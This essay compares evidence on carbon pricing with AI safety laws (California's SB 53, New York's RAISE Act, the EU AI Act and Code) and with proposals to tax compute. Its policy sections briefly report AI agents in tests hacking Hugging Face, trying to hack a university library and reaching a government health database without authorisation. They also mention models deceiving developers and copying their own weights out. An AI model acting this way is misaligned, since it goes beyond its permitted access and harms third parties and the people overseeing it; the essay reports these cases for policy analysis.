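A plant that burns fuel must take part in the market if its capacity is 20 megawatts or more. A company with a 25-megawatt plant and a 5-megawatt plant is therefore in the market, while a company with two 15-megawatt plants is not, although both have 30 megawatts in total. This rule let Colmer and colleagues match 149 regulated companies with similar unregulated ones in the same industries and compare how their emissions changed.

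The two groups followed much the same path until trading began. The regulated companies then cut their emissions by 14% relative to their matches in the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, and by 16% in the second, from 2008 to 2012. Companies had a reason to cut emissions in the first phase even though its permits became worthless, because permits for the second phase were already trading at €15 to €20. A company choosing a new furnace in 2006 had reason to expect that it would pay for carbon throughout most of the furnace's life.

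Colmer and colleagues found that the regulated companies invested in cleaner production. They found no evidence that the companies cut emissions by producing less or by buying carbon-intensive parts from elsewhere, which would have moved the emissions instead of preventing them. Output and employment did not fall detectably, and the companies did not import more inputs or switch to buying more electricity.

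A carbon price can cut emissions without reducing output. Suppose a new kiln costs $10 million, saves $8 million in fuel over its life and prevents 100,000 tonnes of emissions. Without a carbon price, the company would lose $2 million by buying it. At $30 a tonne, the kiln also saves $3 million in permits, so the company buys it and then has lower running costs than before. At $10 a tonne, the company would still lose $1 million by buying it, so it would keep the old kiln.

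Even after matching, the regulated companies typically emitted about two and a half times as much as their counterparts, so something other than the market could have affected the two groups differently. Colmer and colleagues also cite one study that found reductions in Norway and others that found none in Germany or Lithuania. *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2022) used data on plants in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, and estimated that the system reduced emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012, with no significant effect on profits or jobs. A reduction of around 10% in the covered plants is therefore plausible, but it probably differed a lot between countries.

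### Prices compared with rules and subsidies

Most countries with a carbon price also have efficiency standards, subsidies for clean energy and sometimes bans. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) tried to compare all of these policies in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*. They looked for sudden large drops in emissions that comparable countries did not share, then checked whether a government had introduced or tightened a policy within about two years of each drop. Most evaluations work in the opposite direction, starting with a policy and looking for its effect.

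A study of around 1,500 policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022 found 69 large drops in emissions, 63 of which coincided with a policy. The average drop was 19.4%. About 70% of the 63 drops that coincided with a policy coincided with two or more.

Most types of policy did better in combination. In the buildings sector, bans and phase-outs were associated with an average emissions drop of about 32% when combined with other policies and about 13% alone. Labels on cars and appliances never coincided with a large drop by themselves, though this may be because governments rarely introduced them alone. Taxation, which in this study includes fuel taxes and permit markets, was the only instrument that did about as well alone as in combination across all four sectors.

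The most effective policy also depended on who had to respond. In rich countries' industries, pricing alone accounted for 43% of the successes, which makes sense because profit-maximising companies watch their costs. Drivers and homeowners often think less about future fuel bills, and combinations of policies did better in those sectors. Pricing with subsidies made up a third of the successes in rich countries' transport, compared with a fifth for pricing alone.

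In developing countries, Stechemesser and colleagues found no case in which pricing led to a large drop in emissions from electricity. Where the state controls electricity prices, a power company may have little reason or freedom to respond to a charge. OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) adds that prices in some of these countries were too low. However, the evidence is thin, because the percentages in the study imply only three large drops in this group. Pricing made up about 13% of the policies, so even if it worked as well as the others, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of the three drops involved it.

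In Britain, the effect of the carbon price is hard to separate from the effects of other policies. Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for power companies in 2013, and emissions from electricity dropped sharply in 2015 and again in 2016. Earlier studies attributed most of the drop to the price. But Britain also tightened air pollution standards, subsidised renewable power and announced that it would phase out coal. A power company deciding whether to close a coal plant would have considered the price and these other policies together.

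The study cannot show how often each kind of policy works. It found 63 successes among 1,500 policies, but the true success rate could be higher than 4% because the method missed any drop smaller than somewhere between 4.5% and 13%. Many of the reductions in the carbon pricing studies would have been too small for this method to detect. Michael Grubb, an energy economist at University College London quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, called it the most sophisticated study to date but objected that it overlooks thousands of smaller efforts and their cumulative effect.

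### Measuring, checking and punishing

A government can charge for carbon dioxide because it is fairly easy to measure. Burning a known amount of a known fuel releases a predictable amount of gas, so an inspector can check a plant's emissions against its fuel bills. Some taxes need even fewer measurements because governments collect them from fuel suppliers, who pass the cost on to their customers.

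The charge also applies to actual emissions, so nobody has to estimate what a company would have emitted otherwise. Such estimates inflated many carbon credits. Some governments bring this problem back by letting companies cover part of what they owe with credits. California, South Korea and China allow this up to a limit, according to the World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard*, while the European market does not.

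Companies have a reason to report less than they emit, so someone else has to check. In the European market, an accredited verifier must confirm each plant's annual report. At a carbon price of $50 a tonne, a plant saves $50 for every tonne it hides. If inspectors find one hidden tonne in four, hiding emissions is profitable unless the plant expects to pay more than $200 for each tonne they find. European plants that hand in too few permits pay €100, adjusted for inflation, for each missing tonne and still have to supply the permits.

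### How much of the world pays, and how much

By 2026 governments had 87 carbon pricing policies, which covered just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The average price was nearly $21 a tonne, double the price a decade earlier, and the policies raised more than $107 billion in 2025. If that average covers only priced emissions, the average across all global emissions was about $6 a tonne.

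The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2024* (2024) notes that an international commission recommended a carbon price of $63 to $127 by 2030 to keep warming well below 2°C. The average price in 2026 was a third of the low end of that range.

Schemes vary widely around the averages. The table gives the World Bank's 2026 figures for five of them. The last column multiplies the price by the share of emissions covered, which gives the scheme's average price across all of the jurisdiction's emissions.

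| Scheme | Price per tonne | Share of emissions covered | Price spread over all emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Emissions Trading System | $85 | 36% | $31 |
| California permit market | $29 | 76% | $22 |
| South Korean permit market | $10 | 78% | $8 |
| Chinese national permit market | $12 | 52% | $6 |
| Japanese carbon tax | $2 | 80% | Under $2 |

Japan's tax covers the largest share but probably does little by itself, because few cuts cost less than $2 a tonne. Under China's carbon price, the government hands out permits in proportion to how much a company produces, so the number of permits can grow with output. Companies have a reason to emit less per tonne of steel or unit of electricity, but their total emissions can still rise.

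Gaps in carbon pricing matter most where companies can move to avoid the price. Manufacturers can shift production to a country without a carbon price. Ships can refuel almost anywhere, so governments have tried to agree on a single charge for international shipping. Those talks ended without a deal on 4 December 2026, according to a Reuters report listed by Bush (2026).

### Surviving the next election

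People see the cost of a carbon price on their fuel and heating bills, while the benefit is spread across the world and over decades. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later. Canada ended its federal charge on consumer fuels in April 2025, although it had returned most of the money to households. British Columbia also abolished its carbon tax, which began in 2008 and was one of the most studied in the world. Global revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20% to $27 billion in 2025, mainly because of the Canadian decision, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

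Canada and British Columbia kept their charges on large industrial emitters, at about $68 a tonne. Voters rarely see those costs directly. Companies also pay only for emissions above a standard for their output, which makes the charges easier for industry to accept while still rewarding each tonne cut.

The risk of repeal makes a carbon price less effective even while it is in force. If a company spends $10 million on equipment that cuts its emissions by 50,000 tonnes a year, it recovers the money in four years at a carbon price of $50 a tonne. If the government abolishes the price after two years, as Australia did, the company recovers only half. A company that expects early repeal will keep its old equipment and pay the charge until it ends.

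## When pledges become law: California, New York and the European Union

The first AI safety laws mostly require practices that the leading developers had already promised. They do not put a price on AI risk, because it can't be measured in tonnes the way emissions can. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lawmakers noted that major developers had already made published safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Anthropic's framework was an early model for what California, New York and the European Union now require.

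### What the three laws require

The table compares SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and the EU's AI Act together with the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. An operation is a single calculation during training, and the total number roughly indicates how powerful the model is.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
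| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Models | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Generally above 10²⁵ |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it | Send it to the EU's AI Office and follow it, with a public summary where needed |
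| New model | Public report by the release date | Same | Report to the AI Office, normally by the release date |
| Serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
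| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | European Commission |

Under SB 53, developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents. However, they face no fine for ignoring these duties, because the law's penalties apply only to the larger companies. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Employees who work on these risks can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

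New York's law follows California's closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York's main addition is an office within its Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can write detailed rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office shares enforcement with the state's attorney general.

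In the EU, the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) calls a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, sets out one way to meet these requirements. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

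These laws contain three kinds of duty: to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report safety incidents to the authorities, and to meet a standard set by someone other than the company. California and New York rely almost entirely on frameworks and incident reports. The EU comes closer to imposing an outside standard.

### What lawmakers took out

Both American laws replaced bills that would have gone further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, its successor, SB 53, left out several of the most disputed parts, including a requirement to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's provisions on developers' liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It drew on *The California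 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote after the veto and which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying also weakened SB 53.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, drops this ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

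The requirements that survived in both states were largely things the biggest developers already did. The laws should therefore affect those companies less than they affect large developers that had published little.

### Why a binding promise may become a weaker one

A company that broke a White House pledge risked embarrassment, but California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write for themselves. The state can now seek a penalty for an unkept promise without showing that it misled a customer.

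The penalty is small, though. In the earlier example, a $10 million safety measure left the developer $5 million worse off, or $13 million if a rival took its business. If the developer had promised the measure in its framework and skipped it, one violation would cost at most $1 million. Even if the state were certain to find out, keeping the promise would be cheaper only if a court counted more than 5 violations, or more than 13 with the rival. At a 10% chance of detection, those thresholds rise to 50 and 130. The EU's maximum penalty is much larger. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover it is $600 million, and a 10% chance of paying that is an expected cost of $60 million, which exceeds either loss.

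Detection of violations in California is also haphazard. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The larger problem is that a company can avoid breaking promises by making fewer of them. Suppose one developer promises three outside reviews before every release and completes two, while another promises outside review "where appropriate" and completes none. The first has violated SB 53, but the second probably hasn't, even though it did less. A higher penalty would give companies a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

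SB 53 limits this somewhat. A framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use, so a company can't leave out the awkward ones. But the law sets no minimum standard for most of them. A company may also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would not have prevented a change like Anthropic's removal of its general pause commitment in February 2026, but it would have made the change public.

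In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can have good reasons to separate the two, since it can make a voluntary policy more ambitious if missing a deadline is not an offence. But the state may then not be able to enforce the promises the public knows best.

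In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It argued that the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability.

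OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but a company that writes its own rule and explains it after a release has a considerable advantage over whoever enforces it. A second accusation is easier to check than a dispute over ambiguous wording, because outsiders can look for the documents in question. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its newest models.

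### The hack that nobody had to report

Incident reporting requirements apply regardless of what a company has promised, so they avoid the problem of vague frameworks, but they cover only what counts as an incident. California said that the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

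The reason is the legal definition, which has four categories. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same is true of the theft of model weights. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A lawyer might have argued that the hack fit this last category, but the state did not.

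Other incidents probably also fall below the threshold. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four campaign groups filed against five developers in November, lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and access to Georgia's paywalled vote counts. It does not allege that any of these injured anyone. But a regulator trying to prevent a disaster needs to know about the failures that precede it, and most of those do little damage.

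The EU's Code defines reportable incidents more broadly. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Such breaches include a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition better, though OpenAI could dispute whether the duty covers an experimental model it had not put on the European market.

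In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law when it was a bill.

### How close Europe comes to an outside standard

The Code's safety chapter describes adequate care in much more detail. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. They must also protect unreleased weights against outside thieves and insiders.

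Signatories also agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to a pause commitment backed by law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google weakened their voluntary pause promises while remaining signatories to the code. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can question those criteria, and the AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks applies regardless of them, so unlike in California, the company does not make the final decision. How much this matters will depend on whether the Commission is willing to tell a developer that its criteria are too loose.

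Most large Western developers signed the Code. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. As of January 2026, Meta was the most prominent company that had refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. Meta complained in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

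Meta refused to sign the Code, but it must still comply with the AI Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods do so. The Commission has promised signatories more trust, and it must consider commitments under the Code when setting fines. Signatories also belong to a Commission taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. A company has better reasons to join a voluntary code like this than a free-standing pledge, because staying out does not free it from the underlying duty.

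Signing the Code does not guarantee that the public learns more. Signatories send full documents to the AI Office but have to publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce risk. Mistral, an EU-based signatory, came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, which relies mostly on public documents.

### What has changed so far

The clearest response came before any enforcement, when five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index published or expanded their frameworks as the deadlines approached. The timing suggests that a legal deadline may have achieved what the Seoul pledge did not, but it is not conclusive, because companies were also responding to more capable models, to one another and to the index itself.

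There is no publicly known penalty under SB 53 or fine on a model developer under the AI Act. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, California opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena around the start of October, a day after reports that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up its own inquiry into several developers. When California sued in November, the title page of the Attorney General's complaint cited the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

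The older laws probably offered more than SB 53, since a court can use them to order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53 provides only for penalties. Only the Attorney General can seek those penalties, so the campaign groups, which also used unfair competition law, could not have done so. SB 53 may still matter in such cases, because a published framework gives any plaintiff a detailed record of what the company said it would do.

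A reporting law with a lower threshold might also have prevented California's dispute with OpenAI over documents, because many of the incidents would have been on file before anyone had to issue a subpoena.

None of this shows whether the laws have made AI safer. SB 53 is eleven months old, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, and New York's law has not taken effect. California's first official summary of incidents, due in 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated, and the underlying reports are exempt from public records requests. Researchers will also struggle to find a comparison group, because only a few companies train models near SB 53's thresholds, and most of the leading ones are subject to several of these laws.

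### The case against mandates

The most common objection is cost, especially if every state writes its own rules. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer warned Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that bills like those in California and New York impose costs outside the state that outweigh their local benefits, and may therefore violate the US Constitution. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

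The objection is stronger against 1,000 different bills than against these two laws. New York rewrote its act to match California's, Illinois has passed a similar law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Developers already produced much of the paperwork, and SB 53 accepts their usual model documentation in place of a separate report. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be about 1% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and 0.025% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

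That difference also explains the fear of capture, meaning that large companies will shape the rules to keep smaller ones out. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggests that OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 raised the question of whether regulation would shield it from competitors. A company that has just paid for better test environments does gain if its rivals must pay for them too. But the rule could still be worth having, and the revenue threshold spares the start-ups that such a barrier would hurt most. So far, lobbying has had a more visible effect in weakening regulation, by removing duties from SB 53.

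Rules can also become outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a free-market think tank, argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can, so regulation should start with mandatory transparency. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, warns that legislating early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave people exposed. On this view, SB 53 is a way to collect evidence for writing better rules. An author of the report has since joined Anthropic and an adviser on it has joined OpenAI, but the reasoning does not depend on trusting either company.

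This approach depends on evidence being reported, and SB 53's incident threshold excluded the most informative case of its first year. The computing threshold may similarly exclude dangerous models if developers learn to build them with fewer operations. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of covered models and developers. This requirement does not cover the definition of an incident, and only the legislature can adopt the recommendations.

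The remaining objection is that regulators lack the expertise to judge what they receive. California sends its reports to an agency that mostly handles fires, floods and earthquakes, and New York gave the job to its financial regulator. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR told Congress many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Few civil servants could tell whether such monitoring works. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation. New York's office will be able to charge large developers for its costs, which should help it hire. The lack of expertise is a more serious problem than the cost of compliance, because a regulator that can't tell a good framework from a bad one will check only that the document exists.

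### The bills before Congress

The federal government has mostly opposed state laws on frontier AI. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation, according to the National Law Review. By December 2026, however, members of Congress had made three proposals that would go well beyond the state laws, though none has been enacted.

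Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require of a developer before anything has gone wrong:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
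- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The power to block a release would take the final decision away from the company, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. It would also make the regulator's expertise far more important, since a mistaken refusal could cost a developer billions, and the public could suffer even greater harm if a dangerous model were approved. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months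 after it became law, so even if Congress voted quickly, frontier developers would remain under state law, European law and their own promises until the middle of 2028.

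## How far the evidence from carbon carries over to AI

There is better evidence for carbon pricing than for any AI safety pledge or law, and several researchers have proposed charging AI developers in a similar way. Christoph (2026) makes the fullest case for the comparison in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. Christoph argues that voluntary safety commitments have left developers' incentives unchanged, cites a fall of roughly 47% in emissions covered by the European carbon market, and concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all".

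The 47% is a total, so it includes cuts that would have happened without the market. Studies of the market's early years estimate that the price itself cut emissions by closer to 10%. Even a 10% cut in the chance of an AI disaster would be valuable, but a government trying to achieve that with a price would first have to decide what to charge for.

### What a government could charge for

| Charge on | Can inspectors count it? | What the charge misses |
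|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes, from chips and data-centre records | Differences in danger between models that use the same amount |
| Tokens sold (the pieces of text a model reads and writes for customers) | Yes, from sales records | Training, testing and other use inside the company |
| Incidents | Only if someone reports or discovers them | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident |
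| Expected harm | No | In principle, nothing |

A charge on tokens sold would not have applied to the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own tests. A charge on incidents might have applied, but it would also have given OpenAI a reason to hide them.

A tax should be based on expected harm, but estimates of that harm vary widely. In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, the economist Charles Jones estimates how much society should spend to make human extinction from AI less likely. The average across many simulations is more than 8% of GDP, but in some scenarios the best amount is nothing. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that Jones's modelling supports spending at least 1% of US GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, 1% is $300 billion and 8% is $2.4 trillion. These figures are for safety spending rather than tax rates, but a tax on expected harm would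 depend on the same guesses about how likely a disaster is.

Computing power is much easier to measure than harm, but a charge on it can stop a safer model while a more dangerous one goes ahead. Suppose two developers each plan a model that needs the same amount of computing, but one model would cause $1 million of harm and the other $100 million. The government knows only the average harm, so it charges each developer $50.5 million.

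| $ million | Safer model | More dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit before the charge | 20 | 60 |
| Expected harm to other people | 1 | 100 |
| Gain or loss to society | +19 | −40 |
| Developer's profit after the charge | −30.5 | +9.5 |

The charge stops the safer model but not the dangerous one. Society loses $40 million, compared with $21 million if there were no charge and both developers went ahead. The charge also doesn't reward precautions. A $10 million safeguard that removed 90% of the dangerous model's expected harm would save other people $90 million, but it wouldn't lower the developer's bill. If the safeguard required 10% more computing for tests, the bill would rise by about $5 million.

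Christoph accepts that "Compute is not harm" and proposes permits weighted by risk. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier, so a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of computing. In the example, a multiplier 100 times higher for the dangerous model would correct the charge. But the scheme would depend on the evaluators' estimate of risk, which is closer to the baseline of a carbon credit than to a measured tonne of emissions. Developers would gain from a low estimate, as sellers of credits gained from a high baseline. If the evaluators mistook the dangerous model for the safer one, its developer would pay $1 million instead of $100 million.

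Even the computing total is open to dispute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that technical ambiguities could create loopholes. A developer might, for example, leave out failed training runs or split one large project into several small ones. They also want accounting rules that don't discourage developers from reducing risk.

### What the proposals are meant to achieve

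Most proposals to tax AI have little to do with accidents. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on model use because automation could reduce tax revenue and living standards.

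*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the Sanders and Virginia measures, gives three reasons for a tax: to discourage harm, to share AI's gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for oversight. It suggests taxing unusually high profits to address the gravest risks, but acknowledges that this would not put a price on particular harms. If two developers each had profits $10 billion above the threshold, a 20% tax would take $2 billion from each, even if only one tested its models properly.

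The argument for using a tax to fund oversight is stronger. A tax could pay for inspectors even if nobody knew how to price the risks they were looking for. In the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $100 million, ten times as much. Congress can also pass many tax measures by a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

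In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable permits for computation, but they aim to reduce emissions and help universities and smaller companies compete. Companies that ran their models with fewer calculations could profit. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found more efficient methods when American export controls limited its access to chips. This example also points to a safety risk, because a cap on computing gives developers a reason to get more ability from each calculation, which reduces the computation needed for dangerous abilities too.

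One of the other methods in their survey is closer to safety. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. That could discourage frequent, visible failures but would do little about rare ones, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a $1 billion deposit is an average loss of only $1 million. The developer would also have a reason to keep quiet about any problem.

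*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), an older theoretical paper, models how the price of computing power affects safety. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A higher price leads them to buy less for both. Whether the world becomes safer depends on how much harder it is to make a more capable AI model safe.

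Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing spent on them, and a price rise makes identical developers use a quarter as much computing for each. Performance then halves. The cut in safety computing also halves each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster, but a weaker model is easier to make safe. If the weaker model by itself makes the odds four times better, the two effects together leave the odds twice as good as before. If it improves them by only 40%, the odds end up about 30% worse. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for current models.

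Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidizing a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, because it intensifies the race. A small permit discount for careful developers might have a similar effect, although Christoph's discount would at least depend on the developers' safeguards.

Some economists and campaigners reject taxes on computing. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, thinks panic about AI is producing bad policy. *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, from the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, objects that "Computing is not a vice" like smoking. But governments tax the carbon emitted by heating houses, which isn't a vice either. The better objection is that most computing does no damage, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide does.

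### When a limit is safer than a price

A price, such as a carbon tax, and a limit, such as a cap, can produce the same result if the government knows every cost and benefit. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examined which is better when the government is unsure what it will cost companies to change. The government then can't be sure how much of the activity will remain under a price or what a limit will cost.

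Suppose a chemical does no damage until companies use more than 100 units, which poisons a river and causes a loss of $1,000. The government expects a tax of $5 a unit to hold use to 90 units. If demand is stronger than expected, companies may pay the tax, use 110 units and poison the river, which a limit of 100 units would have prevented.

Now suppose every unit does $5 of damage, however many units companies use. If they use 110 units at a tax of $5, that is not too many, because each unit was worth at least $5 to its buyer. A limit of 90 would have blocked 20 units that were worth having.

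Weitzman summed up the comparison in a formula for the advantage of a price over a limit:

σ²(c − b) ÷ 2c²

The formula treats what the government wants, such as clean air, as a product. In it, c is how quickly the cost of one more unit rises, b is how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about costs. If σ² is 100 and c is 2, a price does better by 12.5 when b is 1, but a limit does better by 100 when b is 10. The formula is an approximation that holds when errors are fairly small.

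Weitzman's most extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them would be inefficient, since some airlines could fly more cheaply than others. But if the government only offered a price per flight, too few planes might come.

Carbon dioxide is more like the chemical that does steady damage. Warming depends on gas that has built up over decades, so each extra million tonnes emitted in a given year does about the same damage. That favours a price on emissions, at least over short periods.

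### Does AI risk rise suddenly?

Some AI dangers seem to rise sharply once a model's capabilities pass a threshold. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is far more dangerous than one that fails at the last step. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI can develop in nonlinear ways and that failures can cascade, for example through connected infrastructure.

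The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, recommends different tools for different dangers. A hard cap on the computing power that developers use for research would address dangers that could appear suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse. Below the cap, a progressive tax would address dangers that grow smoothly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also favours thresholds. Its plan would encourage developers to move resources into less dangerous work, such as new applications, if automated AI research passed a severe-risk threshold.

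But nobody knows where the thresholds are. If the river's breaking point were equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, each extra unit in that range would add 1% of the $1,000 loss, or $10, to the expected harm. Expected harm would rise steadily even though the actual damage would come all at once, so a $10 tax would again make sense. A government unwilling to risk the river at all would have to set the limit at 50 and give up much of the chemical's benefit.

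The case for a limit is therefore strongest when tests can detect a danger before it arrives. Anthropic's trouble interpreting its biological tests suggests that tests often can't do this. The limit should apply to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computing power. A rule against releasing a model until its safeguards work fits Weitzman's argument better than a cap on chips.

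Weitzman found that prices have an advantage when many producers have unrelated costs, because a single price leads those with low costs to do more of the work. This advantage matters less for AI. The leading developers are few and use similar technology, so their costs probably rise and fall together.

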